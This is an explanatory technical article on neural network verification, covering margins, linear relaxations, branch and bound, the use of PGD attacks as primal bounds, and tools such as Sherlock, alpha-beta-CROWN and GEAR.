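# Attacks and simulated trajectories as achievable bounds in neural network verification

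## What does a neural network verifier try to prove?

Neural network verification is a field of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained network meets a stated requirement on every input in a given set. The program that attempts the proof is called a verifier. It must cover the whole set, which usually contains infinitely many inputs, whereas testing covers only the inputs somebody tried.

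For an image classifier, the verifier usually tries to prove robustness, which means that the predicted label stays the same under every combination of pixel changes in a given photograph, provided each pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. Another early test case is a small network that recommends manoeuvres to keep an aircraft from colliding with another. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) included it among their benchmarks in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*. The network reads five inputs and scores five possible manoeuvres, and the benchmark has 188 properties to prove or disprove. Networks also steer machines such as drones and legged robots. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) call a controller network together with the physical system it steers a neural feedback system. The requirement for such a system covers whole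 runs, so from every permitted starting state it must reach its goal and avoid unsafe states on the way.

### The margin

Much of the theory concerns ReLU networks. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and then outputs ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The neuron has two phases: active, when z is positive and the output is z, and inactive, when z is negative and the output is zero. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. Each neuron is linear within a phase, so once the phases of all neurons are known, the whole network is a linear function of its input. But a network with n hidden neurons allows up to 2ⁿ combinations of phases, and the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every instance in reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

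The allowed input set C is usually a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each input. In the photograph example, each pixel has an interval of width 2ε.

Bunel and colleagues reduce every requirement on the outputs to a single number, the margin f(x), which is positive exactly when the requirement holds at the input x. If a weighted sum of the outputs must exceed some threshold, they add a final layer that computes the sum minus the threshold. If several conditions must all hold, they take the smallest of the resulting numbers, and if any one condition is enough, they take the largest. For the classifier, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The verifier then tries to prove that the minimum of f over C is positive. An allowed input with f(x) ≤ 0 is a counterexample.

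Two kinds of number help to answer it. Running the network on any allowed input x′ gives a margin f(x′), and the minimum cannot be higher than that, so f(x′) is an upper bound on the minimum. Optimisation theorists call it a primal bound. It makes no difference how anyone came by x′; a random guess counts as much as the product of a long search. A dual bound comes from the other side, as a number that the verifier has proven to lie at or below f everywhere in C. Together they give

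dual bound ≤ minimum of f over C ≤ f(x′).

A positive dual bound proves the requirement, and a primal bound of zero or less refutes it.

Some papers reverse the sign and maximise the violation. Bunel and colleagues do so themselves in a footnote on image robustness, where the property to prove is that the score of any wrong label minus the score of the right one stays below zero. The attack then gives a lower bound on the maximum, and the proof gives an upper bound. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other and reverses every inequality, so a reader who misses the switch will misread the bounds.

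### A lower bound from straight lines

The dual bound is hard to compute because it has to hold even for inputs that nobody has evaluated. Verifiers compute it by replacing each nonlinear neuron with linear bounds on its output.

Suppose the verifier has worked out that a neuron's weighted sum z lies between l and u for every input in C. If l ≥ 0 the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0 it is always inactive; in both cases it is already linear. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable neuron. For it the verifier uses two straight lines that enclose the ReLU curve:

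αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve, from zero at z = l to u at z = u. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier can adjust its slope α to get the best final bound.

Bound propagation carries these lines through the network, starting from the output. The margin is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs. Where a weight is positive the verifier substitutes the neuron's lower line, and where it is negative the upper line, so that every substitution can only lower the total. What remains is linear in the z values of that layer, and those are in turn weighted sums of the outputs of the layer before. Repeating the step back to the input leaves a single inequality:

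f(x) ≥ a·x + d for every x in C, hence min f ≥ min (a·x + d).

The minimum on the right is easy to find over a box, since each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes its own term smaller. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compares the computation required to that of one backward gradient pass, the calculation engineers routinely use to train networks. The limits l and u come from the same procedure, with the neuron in question treated as the output.

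A network with one input and two hidden neurons is enough to see what happens. Let the margin be

f(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x + 1) + 2·ReLU(x), for x between −2 and 2.

The requirement holds because the minimum of f is 0.2, at x = 0. Both neurons are unstable. The first has a z value between −1 and 3, so its upper line is 0.75x + 1.5, and the second has the lower line αx. Substituting gives f(x) ≥ −0.3 + (2α − 0.75)x. The best choice is α = 0.375, which removes the slope and leaves a dual bound of −0.3, while α = 1 gives −2.8. Even the best bound is below zero, so it does not prove the requirement, although the requirement is true. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) describes such cases as false alarms with spurious counterexamples, which are points that violate the requirement only in the relaxed version of the network.

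The bound is loose because the relaxation treats each neuron separately. At x = 0 the first neuron outputs 1, but its upper line allows 1.5. In a deep network thousands of such errors accumulate, and the relaxation allows them all to be at their worst together, even when no single input could produce that combination. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) tested whether better optimisation would help. It used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the relaxed problem exactly for networks trained on the image sets MNIST and CIFAR. The exact solutions did little to narrow the gap between what attacks reached and what the fast verifiers could prove, which showed that the looseness came mostly from the relaxation itself. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a tighter relaxation that gets past this limit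 while still handling neurons individually, but finding the tightest possible relaxation of a whole network is as hard as answering the original question.

### Splitting the problem

A remedy that takes less computation is to split the problem into smaller regions. In the example, we can divide the interval at x = 0. On the right half, both neurons are always active, the margin is exactly 0.2 + x, and the dual bound is 0.2. On the left half, the second neuron is always inactive and the first has a z value between −1 and 1. Its upper line is now 0.5x + 1, and the dual bound is again 0.2. Both bounds are positive, so the proof is complete. Splitting narrowed the interval from l to u, which either fixed a neuron's phase or brought its two lines closer together.

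The split above is an input split. A verifier can instead pick an unstable neuron and fix its phase, active in one part and inactive in the other. In general, a subproblem combines both kinds of restriction. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a subproblem as a region of inputs together with a list of neurons and the phase required of each.

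In the toy network, fixing the second neuron's phase is the same operation, since that neuron is active exactly when x ≥ 0. But Akinwande and colleagues point out that in bound propagation, a naive phase split may not tighten the bound at all, because the method bounds each neuron independently and does not pass the new constraint on to the rest of the calculation. For example, if the verifier replaces the second neuron by x, as the active phase allows, but still lets x range from −2 to 2, the bound drops to −2.8, which is worse than before the split.

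Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, fixed this with Lagrange multipliers, which move a constraint into the quantity being bounded. If a subproblem requires z ≥ 0, then subtracting βz from the linear bound, for any β ≥ 0, leaves a valid lower bound for the subproblem's inputs. The verifier tunes β along with α. In the example, a suitable β raises the active part's bound from −2.8 back to −0.3, and recomputing the first neuron's limits under the same constraint raises it to 0.2, which matches the input split.

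The repair also matters for combinations of phases that no input can produce. The first toy neuron is inactive only below x = −1, and the second is active only above x = 0, so a search that fixes both of these phases creates an empty subproblem. Naive propagation still computes a bound of −2.8 there, and no neuron is left to split. With the multipliers, the bound can rise without limit, and the verifier discards the subproblem.

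Which kind of split works better depends mostly on the number of inputs. An input split is simple to carry out, tightens the limits on neurons in every layer, and never produces an empty part. Li and colleagues describe halving either the longest side of the box or the side whose width times the absolute value of its coefficient in a·x + d is greatest, and they usually prefer the second. But with hundreds of pixels, cutting one input at a time changes little, and Bunel and colleagues argue for splitting on phases in large convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. They rank the unstable neurons by a rough estimate of how much splitting each one would raise the bound, and they compute the estimates for all of them in one backward pass.

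### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound is the general name for a search that alternates splitting with bounding. Applied to a margin, it runs as follows.

1. Take a subproblem from the list of open ones. At the start the list holds only the original problem.
2. Split it, on an input or on a neuron's phase.
3. Compute a dual bound for each part, and evaluate the margin at one or more inputs inside it.
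4. If an evaluated margin is zero or negative, stop and report the counterexample.
5. Discard each part whose dual bound is positive and return the others to the list. When the list is empty, the requirement is proven.

At any moment, the lowest dual bound among the open parts is a dual bound for everything still undecided. Bunel and colleagues give a slightly more general version that searches for the minimum itself, so it can also discard a part whose dual bound exceeds the incumbent, the lowest margin evaluated so far.

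Splitting can take a lot of computation because each round can double the number of parts. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) says that the search tree grows exponentially and that tighter bounds after each split limit this growth. Graphics processors help a good deal, because bound propagation on one part does not depend on any other. Li and colleagues report processing tens of thousands of parts at once.

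Operations researchers have used the branch-and-bound loop since 1960. Bunel and colleagues used it to give a common account of verifiers that had looked unrelated. Reluplex and Planet came out of satisfiability modulo theories, a technique for deciding logical formulas that involve arithmetic, and their creators described them in those terms. Bunel and colleagues showed that both are branch and bound with phase splits and a linear relaxation, which is tighter in Planet. Reluplex keeps a trial assignment of values to all neurons and tries to fix the ones that break the ReLU rule, which in branch-and-bound terms is a search for a primal bound below zero. ReluVal, which splits on inputs, and Neurify, which splits on phases, fit the same scheme.

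The common description let the researchers swap parts between methods. On the aircraft benchmark, their best combination settled 98.40% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex settled 79.26% within two hours. They warn that some of this advantage may come from a faster commercial solver for the linear subproblems. The solver does not explain the wide difference in success between two of their own methods, which differed only in how they chose which input to split. A variant that kept Planet's relaxation and its way of splitting, but recomputed the neurons' limits after every split, also did far better than Planet. The solvers differed in that comparison too, but the result is consistent with a separate measurement. When the researchers shrank the input region step by step, recomputing the limits gave much tighter bounds, especially in deeper networks.

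### Inputs to try

Step 3 needs inputs to evaluate, and the standard way to find bad ones is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues established as an attack on image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). PGD starts somewhere in C, computes the gradient of the margin with respect to the input, takes a small step downhill, and moves the result back into C if it has left. Each step replaces x with Π(x − η·sign ∇f(x)), where η is the step size and Π returns a point to the allowed set. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes only one such step, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) notes that it turned out to underestimate how vulnerable networks are. Most papers on attacks write PGD with a plus sign, as *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) does, because they use it to increase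 the classifier's loss. PGD is not guaranteed to reach the minimum. In the toy network, it moves towards x = 0 when started at x = 1.5, but stays put when started at x = −1.5, because the margin is flat there. Researchers therefore often use many random starts, and one of the 2017 experiments used 100,000 per image.

### Proven, violated, unknown

A verifier can return three answers. "Proven" means that the dual bounds cover all of C, and "violated" comes with a counterexample that anyone can check by running the network. "Unknown" usually means that the verifier ran out of time before determining the sign of the minimum.

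A verifier is sound if every requirement it reports as proven holds. Bound propagation without splitting is sound, but it leaves many requirements undecided. A verifier is complete, as Wang and colleagues use the word, if it decides every requirement given enough time. Phase splitting can make a verifier complete if the bounds take the fixed phases into account, because the number of neurons is finite and a network with every phase fixed is linear.

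Papers use the words "sound" and "complete" differently, sometimes widely so. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier complete if it answers "true" whenever the requirement holds. An attack that answers "true" whenever it finds no counterexample is therefore complete, though unsound. Bunel and colleagues call a method unsound if it can only refute some false requirements, so even an attack that never claims a proof is unsound under their definition. Szász and colleagues also note that soundness normally refers to the network as a function on exact real numbers, while the deployed network runs on rounded ones.

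The tool that appears most often in this literature is alpha-beta-CROWN, whose development Huan Zhang leads at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. It grew from a bound propagation method called CROWN, and the Greek letters refer to the slopes α and the multipliers β described above. Li and colleagues present it as a general bounding engine. It accepts any function built from a supported list of operations, including sines, products and activation functions other than ReLU, so a user can verify a controller and a model of the physical system as one expression. It combines PGD, bound propagation and branch and bound, and it returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it took first place in both tracks that year. Its developers Zhou, Chavez and colleagues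 state in *Clip-and-Verify* that it also won each year from 2021 to 2025.

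## What does the best sampled value tell the search?

A verifier returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown" when asked whether the margin stays positive everywhere in C. Sometimes a user wants to know how low the margin can go. For example, an engineer will prefer a controller that clears its safety limit comfortably to one that barely clears it, but the minimum margin is positive for both. Branch and bound uses nearly the same loop to check the sign of the minimum and to compute its value, but the inputs it evaluates along the way matter much more when computing the value.

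### Fixed and moving thresholds

In the yes-or-no task, the verifier discards a subproblem when its dual bound rises above zero, and that threshold stays fixed for the whole run. If an attack finds an input with a margin of 0.8, then one with 0.3, then one with 0.02, the search gets no shorter, because a margin of 0.02 is not a counterexample and doesn't raise any dual bound. Only a value at or below zero changes the outcome, and it ends the search at once. If the requirement is true, no such value exists, and the whole proof has to come from the dual bounds. *E-Globe* (Li, Kazi and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that upper bounds quickly reject unsafe cases in its verifier, while most of the effort in safe cases goes into lower bounds.

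In the optimisation task, the verifier searches for the minimum itself. It can discard a subproblem as soon as the dual bound exceeds the incumbent's margin, since no input in that region can have a lower margin. If a new sample lowers the incumbent's margin from 0.8 to 0.3, the verifier can also discard every open subproblem with a dual bound between those two values. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) extend the methods of alpha-beta-CROWN to general nonlinear optimisation. They say a main difference from verification is that the solver has to produce its own pruning threshold and keep improving it.

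Bunel and colleagues show how close the two tasks are. Their algorithm starts with an incumbent value of infinity. The yes-or-no version starts at zero and stops at the first improvement, so it behaves as if it had already found an input with a margin of exactly zero.

When the requirement is true, proving it is also usually easier than finding the minimum. If the minimum is 0.5, a proof requires raising every dual bound above zero, while finding the minimum to within 0.01 requires raising every one to at least 0.49.

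### The optimisation mode of alpha-beta-CROWN

The control tutorial by Li and colleagues sets out the rule for alpha-beta-CROWN. On each subproblem Bᵢ the verifier computes a dual bound Lᵢ and runs PGD to obtain a primal bound Uᵢ. It discards Bᵢ if

Lᵢ > minⱼ Uⱼ,

where the right-hand side is the incumbent's margin. The search continues until it has used up its computation budget. The gap at that point is

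gap = minⱼ Uⱼ − (lowest Lᵢ among the remaining subproblems),

and the tutorial notes that a small gap certifies optimality. For example, a gap of 0.01 guarantees that no allowed input has a margin more than 0.01 below the incumbent's. The guarantee does not depend on how good the attack was, provided the incumbent really is an allowed input.

The formula leaves out the discarded subproblems, but the certificate covers them too. The verifier dropped each one because its dual bound exceeded the incumbent's margin at the time, and that margin can only have fallen since. GEAR's developers write the guarantee as

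min(incumbent's margin, lowest open dual bound) ≤ true minimum,

which also covers the case where no subproblem is left and the incumbent is therefore optimal. They add that the choice of splits and the search for good inputs affect only the speed. GEAR differs from the tutorial in two details. It also discards a subproblem whose dual bound merely equals the incumbent's value, and it stops once the gap is within a set tolerance.

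The minimize() function in alpha-beta-CROWN returns the fields primal_value and x_best, which hold the incumbent's value and the input that reached it. The tutorial's sample code, which chooses a control action, prints them as "Optimal objective value" and "Optimal control action". Those labels are right only if the gap has closed, because a run that exhausts its budget returns the best input it has found, and a better one may exist. Elsewhere the tutorial describes the tool as only "theoretically" a global optimiser, whereas plain gradient descent is fast but usually finds only a local minimum. The quantity to be minimised must be linear in the outputs, so a user with a quadratic objective must compute it inside the function and return it as an extra output.

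### One function, worked through

Let the margin be

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2.2·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1.

The margin is 0.2 left of zero, where both neurons are inactive. It then rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and falls along the line 1.3 − 1.2x to its minimum of 0.1 at x = 1.

Gradient descent that starts left of 0.5 stops on the flat stretch, at 0.2. If it starts right of 0.5, it reaches the minimum. Three quarters of the interval lies left of 0.5, so ten random starts have about a 6% chance of all missing the minimum.

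For the dual bound, the verifier substitutes straight lines as before. The first neuron's z lies between −1 and 1, and its lower line is αx. The second neuron's z lies between −1.5 and 0.5, and its upper line is 0.25(x + 1). The result is

f(x) ≥ αx − 0.55(x + 1) + 0.2 = (α − 0.55)x − 0.35.

The best slope is α = 0.55, which gives −0.35. If descent has already found x = 1, the gap is 0.1 − (−0.35) = 0.45.

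The verifier next splits on the second neuron, which changes phase at x = 0.5. In the inactive part, the margin is ReLU(x) + 0.2, and the lower line with α = 0 gives a dual bound of 0.2. In the active part, both neurons are active, so the margin is exactly 1.3 − 1.2x and the dual bound is 0.1. The lower of the two bounds equals the incumbent's margin, so the gap is zero and x = 1 is optimal. The inactive part needs no further work because its bound of 0.2 exceeds the incumbent's margin of 0.1.

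With an unlucky start, the incumbent's margin would still be 0.2 after the split. GEAR's rule would discard the inactive part because its dual bound equals that value, while the tutorial's strict inequality would keep it. Both rules would keep the active part open. Its linear bound is lowest at x = 1, and evaluating the margin there gives the incumbent that the unlucky start missed. GEAR applies this idea systematically by starting its search for good inputs where the dual bound's linear function is lowest.

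The same function can illustrate two yes-or-no questions. The first is whether f is above 0 everywhere. Both dual bounds are positive after the split, which proves that it is, and the samples play no part in the proof. The second is whether f is above 0.15 everywhere. The point x = 1 is a counterexample, so this is refuted before the verifier has computed any bound. An attack whose lowest value was 0.2 would not have helped with either question, even though it missed the second threshold by only 0.05.

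### Sherlock

The two tasks can also be combined, because a series of yes-or-no questions can find a minimum if samples set the thresholds. Dutta, Jha and colleagues (2018) used this approach in Sherlock, the tool they present in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. Sherlock computes a guaranteed range for a network's output, so it needs both the maximum and the minimum. It finds the minimum as follows.

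1. Evaluate a random input and descend from it to a local minimum, with value v.
2. Ask an exact solver for any allowed input with a value of v − δ or less, where δ is a tolerance that the user chooses.
3. If the solver finds one, descend again from there and return to step 2.
4. If the solver proves that none exists, stop. The true minimum lies between v − δ and v.

Every success in step 3 lowers v by at least δ, so the procedure must end. In the worked example with δ = 0.05, descent from x = 0.3 reaches a value of 0.2. The solver then looks for a value of 0.15 or less, and can only return an x between about 0.958 and 1. Descent from there reaches a value of 0.1. The solver next looks for a value of 0.05 or less and proves that no input gives one, so the search ends after two solver calls.

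The exact solver is Gurobi, a commercial program for mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which means optimisation under linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Sherlock gives each ReLU neuron a variable t that is either 0 or 1, and a constant M larger than any value the neuron can reach:

output ≥ z, output ≤ z + Mt, output ≥ 0, output ≤ M(1 − t).

With t = 0 these constraints force the output to equal z, and with t = 1 they force it to be zero. Gurobi first lets t take fractional values. This relaxation gives a dual bound, and Gurobi then branches on the fractional t's. So the exact solver is also a branch-and-bound search with phase splits, strengthened by extra inequalities that cut off fractional solutions. It keeps its search tree between calls, so it does not have to restart when the threshold changes.

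The descent steps also use the fact that the network is linear on each region of inputs with the same activation pattern. Sherlock solves a small linear program to find the best point in the current region, then perturbs that point slightly at random to cross into the next one.

Local search takes time too, and Dutta and colleagues state when it pays off:

(N₁ − N₂)·T_LP > K·T_local.

Here N₁ is the number of subproblems Gurobi explores on its own, N₂ the number it explores within Sherlock, T_LP the average time to solve one relaxation, K the number of local searches and T_local the average time for each. They could not predict these numbers, since a new incumbent also changes the solver's later choices, so they measured the result on 16 networks with 100 to 6,845 neurons. Most of the networks were control loops that the researchers had "unwound", chaining copies of a controller and a model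 of the physical system over several time steps. On a single processor core, four of the five largest gave these results:

| Neurons | Sherlock, time | Sherlock, subproblems | Gurobi alone, time | Gurobi alone, subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,292 | 8 min 11 s | 2,300 | 1 h 1 min | 16,000 |
| 3,057 | 1 h 7 min | 15,000 | 15 h 1 min | 150,000 |
| 3,822 | 5 h 57 min | 30,000 | timed out | – |
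| 6,845 | 3 min 27 s | 1 | timed out | – |

In the two cases where both methods finished, the reduction in time roughly matches the reduction in subproblems, as we would expect if better incumbents were responsible. On the largest network, the first local search found the optimum and the relaxation of the whole problem confirmed it, so no split was necessary. Sherlock was faster than Gurobi alone on all six networks with the most neurons. Gurobi alone was faster on the smaller ones, though neither took long.

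It is unclear how much of this saving comes from local search. Sherlock stopped once it was within 0.05 of the optimum. The paper gives no tolerance for the direct solve, so part of the saving may come from accepting a less precise answer.

When both methods ran on 23 cores, Sherlock used less total processor time on all but one of the 16 networks, but it explored fewer subproblems on only 7. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to parallel threads exploring more than they need to. The benefit of a good incumbent also depends on the order of the search. The subproblem that contains the minimum always has a dual bound at or below the minimum, so a search that always takes the lowest dual bound next will not split a subproblem whose bound lies above the minimum, even if its incumbent is poor. A good incumbent then mainly lets the search free memory and detect that it has finished. A search that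 goes deep into one branch first, or splits thousands of subproblems at once on a graphics processor, does reach subproblems whose bounds lie above the minimum, and a good incumbent reduces how many of them it splits.

*Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017), an earlier preprint, compares Sherlock with a search whose thresholds are not set by samples. That search used Reluplex, which answers only yes-or-no questions, so the researchers found the range by bisection, repeating the question with ever smaller intervals until they knew the range to within 0.01. On six trained networks with two inputs each, Sherlock took between 1.9 seconds and 9 minutes 48 seconds at a tolerance of 0.001. Reluplex finished the two smallest, in 1 minute 55 seconds and 13 minutes 58 seconds, and ran past the one-hour limit on the other four. The comparison does not isolate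 the effect of sampling, because Reluplex also had a slower linear programming engine, as the researchers acknowledge.

The preprint also shows that a range gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. For an image of the digit 5, the researchers let a block of 5 × 10 pixels in one corner vary. They used Sherlock to prove that the score for "5" never fell below 9.62 and that no other score rose above 5.71. The network therefore always labels the image "5", by a margin of at least 3.91.

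Samples cannot help with Sherlock's final call to the exact solver, which has to prove that no input beats a fixed threshold. On random networks with 250 neurons, Sherlock solved 99 of 100 cases within 20 minutes when 5% of the weights were nonzero, 8 when 20% were, and none when half were.

### What followed

Later work on output ranges has often developed only one of Sherlock's two halves. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) develops the proof. It replaces the network with a smaller one whose weights are intervals and whose output range is sure to contain the original's. The method still solves a MILP, but a smaller one, which takes less time and gives a less precise range.

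*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) also keeps the MILP. It removes weights from the network, which narrows the limits on each neuron and tightens the relaxation. The relaxation's gap shrank substantially even after the pruned networks were trained further, although this is not guaranteed in general. Any resulting certificate applies to the pruned network, which is a different function from the original.

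*A simple algorithm for output range analysis for deep neural networks* (2024) instead uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse point to escape a local minimum. The paper defines its task as finding an interval that contains every output, but a finite run of annealing yields only values that the network has reached. The interval between the lowest and highest of these values lies inside the true range and may be too narrow, and ruling that out would require a dual bound.

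E-Globe and GEAR also bound the minimum from above and below, but they use bound propagation instead of MILP. E-Globe, by Li, Kazi and colleagues, stops once the gap between the bounds is at most a tolerance ε, or sooner if either bound determines the sign of the minimum. An interval of width ε can still contain zero, in which case the user knows the minimum to within ε but not whether the property holds. The researchers therefore call their verifier incomplete, though they say it decides nearly every case in practice.

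GEAR is the best evidence so far that this approach can compete with established optimisers. Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran it on 505 standard nonlinear problems with a limit of 180 seconds each. It solved 421 to a relative gap of 0.0001, while Gurobi, the best of the six solvers they compared it with, solved 401. GEAR solved 38 problems that Gurobi did not, and Gurobi solved 18 that GEAR did not. The developers made these measurements themselves, and they ran GEAR on a graphics processor but the other solvers on ordinary processors. The problems were also general nonlinear programs, so the results are weak evidence of how GEAR would perform on large neural networks.

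### When the gap stops shrinking

The gap is the sum of two errors:

gap = (incumbent's margin − true minimum) + (true minimum − dual bound).

Neither term can be negative, but the verifier sees only the total, because it does not know the true minimum. In the worked example we do know it, and can take the gap apart:

| State of the search | Incumbent | Dual bound | Gap | Error of incumbent | Error of dual bound |
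|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split, unlucky start | 0.2 | −0.35 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Before the split, lucky start | 0.1 | −0.35 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 |
| After the split, unlucky start | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| After the split, lucky start | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the split, most or all of the gap comes from the relaxation. After it, any remaining gap comes from the attack. Someone who saw only the gap of 0.1 in the third row might keep splitting to improve a dual bound that is already exact.

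If a new sample lowers the incumbent's margin by 0.1, the old incumbent was at least 0.1 above the true minimum. Likewise, if a dual bound rises, the old bound was too low by at least the amount of the rise. We learn much less when the values stop changing. An attack can return 0.2 from many different starts because 0.2 is the minimum, or because none of those starts led to a lower one. Li, Kazi and colleagues report that PGD often gets stuck in local minima far from the true one. Their own method found markedly lower margins than PGD on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so at least some of the gap that PGD leaves in such tests is due to the attack.

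Sometimes more splitting cannot improve the dual bound. The GEAR paper gives a small example, which is to minimise x over the interval from 0 to 1, subject to x ≥ ½. The answer is ½. But a dual bound that ignores the constraint is 0 on any piece that contains 0, and one piece always does, however finely the solver divides the interval. The gap therefore stays at ½ even if the incumbent is optimal. As with a naive phase split, the remedy is to bring the constraint into the bound with a Lagrange multiplier. With a multiplier of 1, the quantity to bound becomes x + (½ − x), which equals ½ everywhere.

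The gap can also stall because of the order in which the verifier works on subproblems. The overall dual bound is the lowest bound among the open subproblems, so improving any of the others leaves it unchanged. If several subproblems share the lowest bound, the verifier has to raise all of their bounds before the gap narrows.

An exact solver can show which bound is causing the gap, if the problem is small enough for it to finish. The test is Sherlock's second step, which searches for an input that beats the incumbent by δ. If the solver finds one, the attack missed it. If it proves that none exists, the incumbent is within δ of the minimum, and the rest of the gap comes from the dual bound. For a yes-or-no question, the test is worth running only while zero lies between the two bounds. Once both are positive, the requirement is proven and the remaining gap doesn't affect the answer.

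## How do verifiers look for violating inputs?

alpha-beta-CROWN usually tries to refute a requirement before it tries to prove it. Li and colleagues describe the order they follow for control problems:

1. Run PGD on the margin from a large batch of starting inputs, and stop if any of them reaches a counterexample.
2. Run bound propagation once on the whole input set, without splitting, and stop if the dual bound is positive.
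3. Start branch and bound, and attack again inside the subproblems while the search continues.

If the second stage fails, its work is still useful, because branch and bound starts from the limits it computed for each neuron.

The first two stages can settle many questions without splitting. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the reference page for a MATLAB interface to the tool, includes an example with 20 images of handwritten digits, where each pixel may change by 0.01. With branch and bound off and 100 random starts for PGD, the tool found counterexamples for 13 images, proved the requirement for 4 and left 3 undecided. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built a verifier, SuperSimple, from only these two stages as a baseline for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues list it ninth of 13 tools.

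### What the attack minimises

PGD minimizes a single number, but many requirements combine several inequalities. Li and colleagues give the example of a system that must satisfy g(x) ≤ 0 whenever the state x lies within distance 1 of the origin. The requirement holds at x if x is farther out than that or if g(x) ≤ 0. The verifier therefore defines the margin as the larger of ‖x‖ − 1 and −g(x), and an attack has to make both negative.

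The margin is the larger of the two numbers, so its gradient depends on only one condition at a time. At a state with ‖x‖ = 3 and g(x) = 0.5, the numbers are 2 and −0.5, so PGD moves the state inwards regardless of g, even if g becomes safe on the way. Once the state is inside, say with ‖x‖ = 0.5 and g(x) = −0.3, the numbers are −0.5 and 0.3, and PGD starts to raise g.

Adding the two numbers would use both gradients at once, but the sum can be negative without a violation. For example, when ‖x‖ = 1.2 and g(x) = 0.9, the sum is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, even though the rule doesn't apply to that state. A hinge loss, as usually defined, adds only the positive parts. In this example it equals 0.2, and it reaches zero only when neither number is positive. MathWorks lists "hinge" and "sum" among the modes for choosing the best perturbation.

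Many requirements mix such alternatives with conditions that must all hold. alpha-beta-CROWN can rewrite any mixture of "and" and "or" as a list of clauses that must all hold, where one true inequality is enough for each clause. The margin is then

f(x) = minⱼ maxᵢ Fⱼᵢ(x),

where Fⱼᵢ is the i-th inequality in clause j. An attack has to break only one clause, but it must violate every inequality in it. The competition's files use the opposite convention. They describe the counterexample instead of the requirement, so "and" and "or" change places.

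To prove stability, meaning that a system settles at an equilibrium, engineers look for an energy-like function V that is zero at the equilibrium and positive elsewhere, and show that V falls at every step. But V can't fall at the equilibrium, because the system doesn't move from there and V is already zero. If the requirement were that V must fall everywhere, an attack would find that point and refute every candidate for V, including the valid ones. Li and colleagues avoid this with a small tolerance, 10⁻⁶ in their sample code, and in continuous time they exclude a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.

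### Where the attack starts

Random inputs are poor counterexamples when the input has many dimensions. Suppose the margin depends linearly on n pixel values with equal weight w, and each value may change by up to ε. Changing every value by ε in the direction that reduces the margin lowers it by nwε. Uniformly random changes mostly cancel, so they shift the margin by an amount with standard deviation wε√(n/3). The ratio of the random shift to the largest reduction is 1/√(3n), or 1/96 for a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs. For the aircraft networks, which have five inputs, the ratio is about a quarter.

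On images, finding a counterexample depends almost entirely on following the gradient, and random starts mainly determine which local minimum PGD reaches. If 1% of the allowed inputs lead PGD to a counterexample, 64 independent starts all miss with probability 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. With 10,000 starts, that probability is practically zero.

Random starts can also produce almost the same outputs if the effects of their pixel changes cancel, and PGD may then take them all to the same place. Output-diversified starts differ in their outputs as well as their pixels. Each comes from choosing a random weighting of the network's outputs and taking a few gradient steps that increase the weighted sum. PGD on the margin then begins from the resulting input.

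alpha-beta-CROWN offers this as the attack mode "diversed_PGD". Another mode combines it with the GAMA loss, which adds a reward for moving the predicted class probabilities away from those of the original image. MathWorks gives the extra term an initial weight of 10 and a decay factor of 0.9, so the margin gradually takes over. Plain PGD is the default.

### When to attack, and for how long

The pgd_order setting determines when the main attack runs. MathWorks lists five values without defining them, but the names suggest that "before" and "after" run the attack before or after the first proof attempt, "skip" omits it, and "input_bab" runs it during the input-splitting search. The meaning of "middle" is less clear.

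The settings can differ greatly between problems. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* reproduces a configuration that the tool's developers wrote for the aircraft benchmark:

| Setting | Default | Aircraft benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the attack | before | after |
| Random starts | 64 | 10,000 |
| Steps from each start | 100 | unchanged |
| Bound propagation without splitting | on | off |
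| Seconds of input splitting before PGD starts | probably 10⁸ | 80 |

The last row is the attack's "patience". MathWorks gives the default as "108 seconds", but this is probably 10⁸ with a lost superscript, since the same page gives 108 and 109 as defaults for batch sizes that seem meant to be unlimited. A patience of 10⁸ seconds is about three years, so in practice the timed attack would never start unless the user lowered the value.

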